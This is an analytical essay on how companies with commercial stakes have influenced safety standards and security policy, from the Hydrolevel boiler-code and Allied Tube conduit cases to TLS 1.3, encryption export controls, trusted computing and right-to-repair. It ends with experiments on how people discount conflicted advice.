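The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned the "low-water fuel cutoff", a device that helps prevent boiler explosions by stopping the fuel when the water in a heating boiler falls too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the American market for decades with a cutoff that used a float, which dropped with the water level. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began to sell one that used a fixed probe instead. Boiling water surges and could briefly leave the probe dry even when the boiler was full enough, so Hydrolevel added a time delay to prevent needless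 shutdowns.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, writes a safety code for boilers. The code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. It required the cutoff to act when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the boiler's gauge glass. M&M used the code against Hydrolevel in five steps:

1. Early in 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for years, switched to Hydrolevel.
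2. John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.
3. Another M&M vice president sent the letter. An ASME employee passed it to Hardin, as the society's routine required.
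4. Hardin wrote the reply to his own question. He treated it as "unofficial", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. The employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April.
5. M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hardin claimed that, with a delay, nobody could be sure the water would not reach a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. That is true of a probe mounted exactly at the lowest safe level. But if, to use invented figures, the delay lasts 10 seconds and the water can fall by at most 1 millimetre a second, mounting the probe 10 millimetres higher solves the problem. The appeals court noticed this gap in his argument. Customers would probably have discounted the same claim from M&M, which wanted their business, but on ASME's stationery it looked like the opinion of disinterested engineers.

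The scheme took four years to become public, and ASME's own checks did not find it. Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. The subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm the letter's main point. In June 1972 the full committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning paragraph that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported Hydrolevel's troubles in July 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

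The lawsuit also produced a November 1973 memo in which an M&M executive recommended that the company keep James. The executive praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for M&M's products, called this a planned strategy, and cited M&M's market share of more than 70%. Because the executive was arguing for James's job, he or she had reason to exaggerate James's achievements, so the memo is better evidence of what M&M wanted from its committee seats than of how often it succeeded.

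M&M's parent company and the insurer settled, leaving ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should not have to pay for officials who had acted for their own employers, unless it had approved what they did. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. It held that Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe he spoke for ASME, and that the society's reputation made his letter so damaging. The Court reasoned that if a society were liable only for acts it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its committees. The majority added that it was not ruling on interpretations made in good faith and reasonably supported by safety considerations.

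The three dissenters thought the penalty fell on the wrong party. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, while M&M and the insurer, which had gained from the fraud, had settled for $800,000 between them. ASME later settled for $4.75 million. The dissenters also feared that ASME would stop answering questions about its codes. Instead, it began to publish its written answers for subscribers. The closer review that came with publication revealed a few technical mistakes, which ASME corrected. Publication would have made the 1971 scheme much harder, because Hydrolevel could have read the answer and challenged it before M&M's salesmen spent months showing it to customers.

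### Buying votes against plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that protects wires inside a building. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body whose electrical code many governments adopt as law, was deciding whether to allow PVC plastic conduit. The code already allowed steel conduit. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had proposed the change. One of the association's expert panels rejected the proposal at first, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and demonstrations. The proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

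According to the federal appeals court decision in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (Second Circuit, 1987), Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, then arranged for 155 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. They included employees, sales agents, the agents' employees and the wife of the national sales director. Allied paid more than $100,000 for their fees and travel, or about $650 a vote. Other steel interests brought the total to 230 voters. At the meeting, Allied seated its voters according to a chart, gave them boxed lunches and directed them by walkie-talkie and hand signals. None of them spoke against the proposal.

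The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel, and that vote kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 code. If all 230 recruits voted with Allied, the other voters favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

The NFPA already had a balance rule, which limited any single interest to a third of the seats on an expert panel. But the rule did not cover the annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. The steel companies lost at the panel stage and then won at the annual meeting. When Carlon appealed, the NFPA's board found that Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The association later amended its rules to prevent a repeat.

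### Whether the fire-safety worry had merit

Allied said burning PVC gives off toxic smoke, which is especially dangerous in tall buildings. It admitted in court that it also had a commercial interest in keeping plastic out of the code. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that the concern about toxicity had a scientific basis, and neither side disputed this.

Papers from the plastics companies also support the concern. On 17 April 1980, a month before the vote, members of a plastics trade association met in Cleveland. According to the minutes of the PVC Safety Group (1980), they discussed a government laboratory's finding that burning PVC can produce phosgene, a poisonous gas, particularly when an electric current arcs. The speaker told them that nobody had established whether the amounts were dangerous or tested the gas on animals, and that the laboratory planned no further work.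 Although the members knew the question was open, they prepared a rebuttal instead of a test. The speaker would write it, and the group might shorten it into a leaflet for the NFPA meeting. At the same session, the members denounced the steel industry's "blatant attack" on their product.

The steel makers had at least paid for some research, a Factory Mutual report on PVC conduit, which also gave them a reason to publicise it. Carlon's representative, who was not neutral either, told the meeting that Factory Mutual did not endorse the report. Allied later argued in court that companies with a financial stake are often the only ones willing to pay for expensive safety research, and that the threat of large damages would drive them away from standards bodies. This is a good argument for letting interested companies submit evidence, but it does little to justify paying for 155 voters, few of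 whom had the technical papers they needed to follow the debate.

Later editions of the code allowed plastic conduit with restrictions. The 1984 edition permitted it in buildings less than three storeys high. A later version, reproduced in Solar365's *362-Electrical Nonmetallic Tubing*, allows the tubing in buildings of up to three floors, and in taller ones if it runs behind walls, floors and ceilings that resist heat for at least 15 minutes. These conditions address the danger that Allied had stressed, so the code's writers evidently took it seriously. The danger justified limiting where builders could use the product, but Allied had used it to keep the product out altogether. An official would have been wrong to dismiss the warning because of its source, or to accept the remedy Allied proposed.

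### Why Allied had no immunity

The jury found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it estimated Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he considered lobbying the NFPA much like lobbying a legislature, which competitors may generally do together. Allied's own survey gave this view some support, showing that 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had adopted the code unchanged and another 19 had adopted it with amendments.

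The Second Circuit restored the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The majority reasoned that the NFPA had no official authority and that many of its members had economic reasons to restrict competition. Partisanship is normal in politics, but people trust a technical standard because they expect safeguards to keep members' interests from biasing it. Allied's compliance with the association's rules was no defense, since the rules lacked such safeguards. The ruling covers only the harm that a standard itself causes in the market, such as customers avoiding a product that the code leaves out, because Carlon had claimed no damages for the laws that governments based on the code.

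A company can still tell a standards body that a competitor's product is unsafe. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which supported Carlon on immunity, accepted that presenting accurate technical information about safety problems would generally be lawful. Immunity would matter for the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The labs could jointly ask Congress for a testing rule that burdens open models. If they instead wrote the same rule into a private certification scheme and customers then avoided uncertified models, they could not count on immunity. A developer who sued would still have to prove that the rule unreasonably restrained trade.

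### A wireless group under one company's influence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes many of the standards for wireless networks. From late 2002, its 802.20 working group tried to design mobile broadband that would work in fast-moving vehicles. In a dispute that involved no security claim, the group's leaders presented its choice of technology as a matter of technical merit, while critics suspected that it served the chip company Qualcomm.

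The IEEE 802.20 group chose its main technical proposal in January 2006. Intel and Motorola appealed, saying that they had not had time to prepare alternatives, and there were also complaints that the group's chairman favoured Qualcomm. In a memo, *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006), the chairman of IEEE's standards board told participants that disclosures of their "true affiliations" seemed materially incomplete and that the group seemed to be dominated. In June the board suspended the group. In *Invitation for submissions* (2006), IEEE mentioned four pending appeals and asked anyone with relevant facts to send them in.

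The complainants also had an interest. Intel and Motorola both backed Mobile WiMAX, a competing technology, and Qualcomm accused them of stalling. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* quotes an industry analyst who would not have been surprised if they were, and gives Motorola's reply that it only wanted the group to follow the institute's procedures. Both sides' accusations could be correct. A competitor has the most reason to notice that a committee is biased and to spend money proving it, as Hydrolevel and Carlon did. An official who ignored competitors' complaints would therefore miss most reported abuses.

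In September 2006 the standards board replaced all of the group's officers and created new committees to run its ballots, according to Converge Digest. TMCnet reported that the plan also tightened the rules on disclosing affiliations. In July 2007 the institute gave each company or other organisation in the group one vote. Until then everyone who qualified had voted as an individual, so a company could gain votes by sending more employees or hiring more consultants.

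Suppose that 80 of a group's 150 voters work for one company, and the other 70 come from 35 companies. The one company wins every majority vote if individuals are counted, but has only one vote in 36 if organisations are counted. The new method of counting organisations still depends on honest disclosure, because a consultant who conceals a client looks like a separate organisation. It also gives a two-person start-up as much weight as Intel. Nor does it address cases where 20 separate companies all profit from the same rule, which could happen in a chipmaker's alliance even if each company had a single vote.

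The reformed group published its standard in June 2008, but few networks used it, and the institute shelved the project in 2011. Service providers had meanwhile adopted the mobile version of WiMAX. The investigation may have been entirely justified and still have helped the companies that requested it, because the delay gave their own technology more time to win customers.

### The dispute over TLS 1.3

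TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains it, lets anyone take part and publishes its email discussions. In TLS 1.3, the IETF required forward secrecy for ordinary new connections, so that someone who records encrypted traffic can't read it later by stealing the server's long-term key.

Forward secrecy relies on a method called Diffie–Hellman. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work out a from gᵃ. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ, from which they derive the encryption keys. If the server picks a new b for every connection and then deletes it, nobody can reconstruct the keys afterwards.

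Many banks relied on the lack of this protection. An option in older versions of TLS let a bank copy its server's permanent key to monitoring equipment, which then decrypted traffic inside the bank's data centre. In September 2016 BITS, the technology arm of a trade group for large American financial companies, asked the IETF to keep that option. It argued that banks had to inspect traffic to catch malware and fraud, repair faults and satisfy regulators. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied that the IETF's working group was trying to build a more secure internet.

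Both arguments were about security. Defenders who can't see their own traffic may miss an intruder, while a key that unlocks months of traffic is a valuable target. The banks also wanted to avoid the cost of replacing their monitoring systems, and the vendors of those systems had sales to protect. These interests were visible without a lawsuit because the banks had posted their request and much of their commercial reasoning on a public mailing list. Opponents had interests too, since browser makers and large websites would pay little for new monitoring equipment, which made it easier for them to say no.

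In 2017 and 2018 supporters of monitoring proposed several compromises, including one that required the browser's consent, but the IETF never agreed on any of them and published TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018. That autumn the European standards body ETSI published a variant called eTLS, in which the server keeps the same private Diffie-Hellman key for a long time and shares it with the monitoring equipment. The equipment can combine that key with the browser's public key, which crosses the network unencrypted, to recover the keys for every connection, and an ordinary browser would not detect anything unusual.

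The IETF objected that the name would mislead people into thinking the variant was a form of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security. Neither body changed its rules on participation or voting. In 2019 the variant received its own entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities because it lacks per-session forward secrecy. A bank that uses it only inside its own data centre may have made a reasonable trade-off. But a buyer who sees that a product follows an ETSI standard can't tell that another body considered the central idea and declined to adopt it.

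### What reaches a court and what does not

Cases like Hydrolevel and Allied Tube make abuse look more common than it is. According to the dissenters in Hydrolevel, ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code alone, and the lawsuit concerned one of them. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that the electrical code in Allied Tube was one of 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations. Companies usually sue only when they have lost a lot of money and have evidence of foul play, and the Supreme Court then selects the few cases that raise an unsettled point of law.

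An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose members rig 100 of 10,000 decisions, and a lawsuit follows one in five rigged decisions but only one in a thousand honest ones. That produces 20 lawsuits over rigged decisions and roughly 10 over honest ones. Someone who read only court records would conclude that members rig two-thirds of decisions, when the true figure is 1%.

In the same example, 80 rigged decisions never reach a court, so a short list of cases doesn't prove that abuse is rare either. Hydrolevel learned the truth only after a tip from a former customer, a newspaper article and a Senate hearing. Many companies in its position would have gone out of business without finding out.

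Members with a commercial interest can also produce good standards. TLS 1.3 is an example, apart from the dispute over monitoring. Many of its designers worked for companies such as Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, which wanted web pages to load faster. The new version normally sets up a secure connection with one exchange of messages instead of two. It also dropped several outdated methods that attackers had learned to exploit.

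The companies published each draft and academics tried to break it, so nobody had to trust the companies on security. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used automated proof software to show that a proposed feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user, and the designers fixed the flaw before they finished the standard. Users and companies also wanted nearly the same thing, since a browser maker gains little from a fast connection that criminals can read.

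Their interests differed a little over a feature that lets a returning visitor send data before the secure connection is complete. This saves time, but an attacker can copy the data and send it again, which could repeat a payment. The designers kept the feature, described the danger in the standard, and prohibited applications from using it until their designers had specified how to do so safely.

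## Earlier security alliances and whether their claims held up

The companies that designed TLS 1.3 worked inside a standards body, where academics could attack each draft before anyone adopted it. Companies have also made security arguments to officials through public campaigns, often with claims that nobody had yet tested. Four of these campaigns are old enough to judge: those over encryption exports, security chips in personal computers, Microsoft's dominance and the right to repair.

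### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles how many keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated most encryption software as a weapon and controlled its export. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. Officials wanted to keep stronger encryption away from foreigners whose messages American agencies were reading.

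In March 1998 opponents of the encryption controls formed Americans for Computer Privacy. Citizens for Sound Economy's *CSE Joins Coalition on Encryption* puts the founding membership at nearly 100 companies, associations and non-profits, and Tech Monitor lists Microsoft, Intel, Compaq, Visa, AOL and the US Chamber of Commerce among the supporters. Software companies wanted to sell abroad without making a separate version for foreign customers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that joined at the start, claimed that unilateral controls on strong encryption "will not work" (CCIA, 1998). Three civil liberties groups with no commercial stake, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), welcomed the coalition in a joint statement posted the same day (EFF, 1998).

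Companies had been making the same argument for years, and sixteen experts had already examined it independently for the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of them had clearance to see classified evidence. Otherwise, officials could have replied that critics would change their minds if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew. The thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified evidence.

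The committee found that 40-bit keys offered little protection. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at MIT did it in eight days with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. That computer tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try all 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities and would have taken the same computer up to 2,750 years. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

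The companies' best security argument, that the export rules also weakened products Americans used at home, was correct. Netscape sold a boxed browser with strong encryption, but it limited its free version to encryption it could export because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the free version than the boxed one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not.

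Their broader claims held up less well. The Software Publishers Association had written that economic harm was the "only effect" of the controls. The committee disagreed. It found that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because American products dominated the market and few foreign companies built encryption into general software. Trade groups' figures for the damage ranged from $160 million in known losses in 1993 to as much as $60 billion in computer system sales at risk in 2000. These figures measure different things, and the committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

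The National Research Council judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, while accepting that it would hinder some police and intelligence work. It recommended that the government relax export controls progressively but keep some of them, and allow easy export of products with 56-bit keys. The council was, if anything, too cautious about key length, since in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

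The government moved slowly at first and then went further than the committee had advised. In late 1996 it allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys if the maker promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers after a technical review, except to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). Most open-source encryption needed no review.

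This change in policy doesn't prove that the companies were right, because officials may have had other reasons. Key escrow was a related policy, under which the state would keep the means to decrypt citizens' messages. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the end of key escrow mainly to the industry's warning that it would hold back the growth of American technology companies. If that is correct, officials gave most weight to a sales forecast they could hardly check, and less to the weakness of the products, which was possible to verify.

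Some of the technical evidence against key escrow came from inside AT&T, which stood to profit from escrow. The company had agreed to put the Clipper chip, the government's first escrow device, into an encrypted telephone. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a scientist at AT&T's laboratory, showed that users could bypass the feature that gave the government access, as New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts. His finding deserved extra weight because it hurt his employer's product, and other researchers could repeat the test.

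The coalition also partly funded *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey that counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. At least 167 of the products used strong methods. Two of the five authors worked for a security company, but the survey listed the products and their makers in an appendix, so a sceptical official could look them up. This made the count fairly trustworthy despite its funding.

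The conclusion that foreign products were about as good as American ones was harder to verify. The company that ran an earlier version of the survey had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products on its list. The National Research Council's committee read some of the brochures and found serious flaws in the products. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

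The companies predicted lost sales more confidently than their evidence justified, but they were right that a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security would weaken everyone's. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls loosened, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using the short keys of the export era, because the programs still accepted them.

### Trusted computing

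In 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a security chip for personal computers. InfoSec News' *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) gives the alliance's stated goal as "improved trust in the PC platform". The members sold computers, processors and software, so they would all have earned money from a feature that persuaded businesses to replace old machines. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members included AMD, took over the work in 2003.

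The chip keeps a record of which software a computer has started:

1. Before the computer runs each program at start-up, it calculates a hash of that program. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
2. The chip combines the new fingerprint with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, fingerprint). Software can add to this record but can't undo it without restarting the computer.
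3. The owner or a program can "seal" data, such as the key to an encrypted disk. The chip then releases the data only if its current value matches the one at the time of sealing.
4. The chip can also sign its current value and send it to an outside company, which learns what software the computer is running. Engineers call this remote attestation.

The security case depends on the first three steps. If an attacker replaces part of the operating system, the value changes and the chip does not release the disk key. A thief who removes the disk gets only scrambled data.

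Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that a computer built to this design would be more trustworthy to software and media companies but less so to its owner. For example, a dominant word processor could seal every document so that no other program could open it. The chip would not unseal the document for a competing program, because that program would have a different fingerprint. In *‘Trusted Computing’ and Competition Policy*, Anderson placed this in a longer history of dominant suppliers, from IBM to Microsoft, that tried to lock customers in and extend their control from one product to another.

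Such a lock could let a dominant supplier raise its price without improving the product. In a hypothetical market where converting an employee's files for a rival program costs 50, the supplier can charge about 50 more than the rival before customers leave. If sealed files raise that cost to 300, the supplier can charge about 300 more than the rival.

Defenders of the design replied that Anderson had confused the chip with Microsoft's more ambitious Palladium project and with software that stops people from copying films and music. They compared the chip to encryption, a neutral tool that can protect good and bad applications alike, and said that critics ignored its value for protecting people's own keys and files. They described the chip fairly, but Anderson's warning was about what a dominant company would do with it, and the specification could not settle that question.

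Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium. From 2007, some versions of Windows could use the chip to protect the key to an encrypted disk, much as the alliance had promised. On some laptops, however, researchers have read disk keys from the wiring between the chip and the processor. In 2021 Microsoft made a recent version of the chip a requirement for Windows 11, which ruled out many computers that still worked. The requirement improved the security of new machines and gave customers a reason to buy one.

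The word-processor lock that Anderson feared has not become normal on personal computers, and rival programs still open Microsoft's documents. Companies have used attestation, a check of a device's software, to limit what owners can do, though mostly to stop cheating and fraud. Some online games and many banking apps refuse to run on a device that fails the check. It's hard to say whether Anderson was wrong about the incentives, because Microsoft was under antitrust supervision at the time and his warnings may have made a lock too risky to attempt.

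### The report on Microsoft's monopoly

Microsoft and CCIA both supported looser controls on encryption exports in 1998, but by 2003 they were opponents. On 24 September 2003, CCIA published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software put national security at risk. They reasoned that when nearly every computer runs the same system, one flaw can bring down nearly all of them. They wanted governments to diversify their own software and to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

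CCIA's members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, which competed directly with Microsoft, and the group had supported antitrust investigations of Microsoft in America and Europe. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the report's authors might have undermined their independence by working with CCIA. Another trade group called the report "marketing by fear", according to Mark (2003). Microsoft belonged to that group, so both groups had members with money at stake.

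The lead author, Dan Geer, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that dismissed him as the report came out. According to EDRi, @stake said it did so because he had not obtained approval to release the report. Microsoft was one of @stake's biggest customers. *The Cost of Principle* (2003), a blog post from that month, reports that @stake denied Microsoft had applied any pressure, and adds that @stake may have needed none, since it could guess how such a customer would react.

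Geer's opinion led to his dismissal, which makes his sincerity more credible, even though he may not have expected to lose his job. The dismissal doesn't make the opinion more accurate, but it should affect how an official interprets other experts' silence. If security specialists whose employers depended on Microsoft could expect similar treatment, few would have endorsed the report even if they all agreed with it.

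To examine the technical claim without reference to Geer or Microsoft, suppose that any operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw serious enough to disable every computer running it. The table compares a country where everyone uses one system with a country where four systems have equal shares and unrelated flaws.

| | One system | Four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of computers disabled in a year | 10% | 10% |
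| Chance that at least half go down in the year | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that all go down in the year | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance that some go down in the year | 10% | 34% |

In this example, variety replaces a rare catastrophe with more frequent, smaller failures, but doesn't reduce average damage. A country that could cope with losing a quarter of its computers, but not all of them, should want variety. A company that needs all its computers, or fears a thief who needs only one way in, might be safer with a single well-maintained system. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, objected to the report partly because standard software saves money, and some of that money could pay for maintenance.

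Contagion strengthens the case for variety. Suppose an infected computer contacts four others before someone cleans it. If all of them run the same software, each infection causes four more and the outbreak grows. If only one in five does, each infection causes 0.8 on average and the outbreak dies out. However, the Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most of about 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes, although they were a tiny share of the computers on the internet. Low market share did not protect them because the worm spread too quickly for anyone to clean machines in time.

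In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many large organisations had bought the same product. The failure supports the general claim about uniformity better than the specific accusation against Microsoft. The uniformity that mattered came from a security vendor, so breaking up Microsoft's monopoly would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

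The paper's argument about the danger of uniform software was sound, but its argument for its remedy was much weaker. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) similarly agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a security risk but called the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". Governments never restructured the software market on these grounds, so nobody knows how much doing so would have improved security. Rival systems often share components, which would have reduced the benefit.

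The signatories of the July 2026 open letter use the same reasoning when they call a few closed models single points of failure. That reasoning applies equally to a popular open-weight model, because every copy starts with the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

### Repair laws

In 2018 about a third of American states were considering laws that would require manufacturers to supply independent repair shops with parts, manuals and diagnostic software.

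Manufacturers lose repair revenue and some sales of new devices when a right-to-repair law passes. In January 2018, several trade groups told a Washington State committee in a letter that its right-to-repair bill would have "grave unintended consequences" for the operation, security and safety of products, according to the Security Industry Association's *SIA and Other Organizations Jointly Oppose “Right to Repair” Legislation*.

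The Security Innovation Center appeared soon afterwards. Techdirt's *Wireless Carriers, Hardware Companies Use Flimsy IOT Security To Justify Attacks* (2018) reported that a New York public relations firm had created the Center with backing from the trade groups CTIA, CompTIA and NetChoice, and that the firm's founder was the Center's executive director. According to an opinion piece in Resource Recycling (2018), all of the Center's members were already lobbying against repair laws. Both publications were hostile to the Center, but an official could check these facts in the Center's own press release and membership list.

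The Center also had a qualified security adviser, Earl Crane, who had worked at the White House. He testified to a Vermont task force (*Breaking Integrity*; Crane, 2018) and warned in a newspaper article, quoted by E-Commerce Times, that repair laws would give "a roadmap to those who want to infiltrate consumer products". Other security professionals disagreed and formed a group, Securepairs, to support the laws.

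The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, asked both sides for evidence. On 13 March 2019 its staff publicly called for empirical research and data on specific questions, such as the risks of repairs by consumers and independent shops, and separately invited general comments. In July they held a public workshop where Crane debated a researcher from Securepairs. They also met manufacturers and trade groups individually and asked again for data on liability.

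The call drew 22 responses and the invitation 68 comments. Most of the 22 contained no empirical research, as the FTC's *Nixing the Fix* (2021) notes. The manufacturers did explain how a repair could go wrong:

- Microsoft wrote that a device in a repair shop may contain passwords and financial records, and that a careless repair could damage the hardware that protects them.
- CompTIA wrote that diagnostic tools can open up a whole device, and that one badly repaired product could endanger others on the same network.
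- Makers of household appliances wrote that their certified technicians had training and contracts that held them accountable.

These dangers are real, but authorised shops also handle passwords and use diagnostic tools. To justify a restriction, manufacturers needed to show that independent shops caused more harm. The FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise customers' data. It found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications overall. The commissioners voted 4–0 to send the report to Congress. Two of them noted that it had left out intellectual property rights, which might justify some restrictions.

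The absence of data is evidence against the manufacturers' claim, but it is not decisive. The appliance makers had told the FTC that they track repairs made by their own networks, so they could have supplied at least half of the comparison. They may have known much less about independent shops. Suppose an official starts with a 50% belief that independent repair is more dangerous, and thinks that if it is, there is a 60% chance that some manufacturer could and would document it. If none does, she should lower her belief to 29%. The FTC went slightly beyond its evidence when it wrote that independent shops with the right parts and information would be equally capable of limiting security risks. It based this on the views of repair advocates and the long experience of independent car mechanics.

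The evidence about batteries was similarly thin. Lithium-ion cells can catch fire if someone punctures them or installs the wrong type, but manufacturers cited only one incident, involving a phone in Australia in 2011. The FTC also pointed out that manufacturers had made the problem worse by not printing the battery chemistry on the label. Cells of one common size look identical but can have any of about six chemistries. A company that feared dangerous repairs could have improved its labels without excluding independent shops.

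New York passed a right-to-repair law for electronics in 2022, and Minnesota and California followed in 2023. Apple, which had long opposed such laws, supported California's after legislators made clear that the company would not have to help anyone disable security features. That exception addresses the manufacturers' most specific worry and leaves most repairs open to competition.

### What separated the claims that survived

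All four campaigns served the commercial interests of the companies behind them, so that motive can't explain why some of their claims held up better than others. The table lists each campaign's claims separately.

| Case | Held up | Failed or remains unproven | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | 40-bit keys were weak, and the rules weakened products at home | Lost sales were the only effect; the size of those losses | Keys that anyone could try to break; products on sale |
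| Trusted computing | The chip can protect disk keys | The broad promise of a trustworthy PC | A published specification and working chips |
| Microsoft's monopoly | Uniform software can fail all at once | Curbing the monopoly would make countries much safer | Records of worms and other mass failures |
| Repair laws | Repairs can expose data and damage security hardware | Independent shops cause more harm than authorised ones | Repair records, which manufacturers did not submit |

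The claims in the second column mostly describe how something works, and a competent outsider could test them without the companies' help. The companies then moved to the claims in the third column, which are mostly comparisons or forecasts, without supplying the extra evidence these need. One example is enough to show that a repair can expose data, but showing that authorised shops are safer takes records from both authorised and unauthorised shops. Allied did the same with plastic conduit when it used a real danger, toxic smoke, to argue for keeping the product out of the code.

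Support from people with nothing to sell was a useful but unreliable sign that a claim would hold up. Civil liberties groups and most cryptographers backed the encryption companies, and many security professionals opposed the manufacturers on repair. But Anderson had no competing chip to sell, and his most serious prediction about trusted computing has not come true on personal computers.

Whether companies wanted the government to act also made little difference to how well their claims held up. The encryption companies and the device manufacturers both asked the government not to intervene, but the encryption companies had much better evidence.

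The encryption dispute shows that companies can be right about security even when they stand to profit from the answer. The repair dispute shows that a claim can lack evidence even when qualified experts support it and the danger is plausible. Four cases are too few to show how often either happens. If two of four claims had held up, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of claims that hold up would run from 7% to 93%, even if the cases had been chosen at random.

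These four cases, like the lawsuits over standards, stand out because they were controversial, so they are not a random sample. Anyone who looks for a pattern in them already knows how they ended and could find one by chance. A feature that is present in half of all campaigns and unrelated to whether their claims hold up would still match the outcomes of four cases one time in 16. Someone who tried eight such features would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match. To find a dependable rule, a researcher would have to list every security claim that trade groups made in some past year, without knowing the outcomes, and then find out what became of each one.

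## Experiments on how people discount interested advice

An official who hears a new security claim can't wait fifteen years to see whether it holds up, so she has to decide right away how much to discount it. Experimenters have tested how well people do this, mostly by telling only some listeners that their adviser has something to gain.

### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid students to guess the value of the coins in six jars. Listeners saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. A listener earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results for the 147 students.

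One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their listeners to be accurate. In the other two groups, an adviser earned more the further the listener guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Listeners in only one of these two groups saw a note, in large bold type under the advice, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed.

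| Average per jar | Same interests | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
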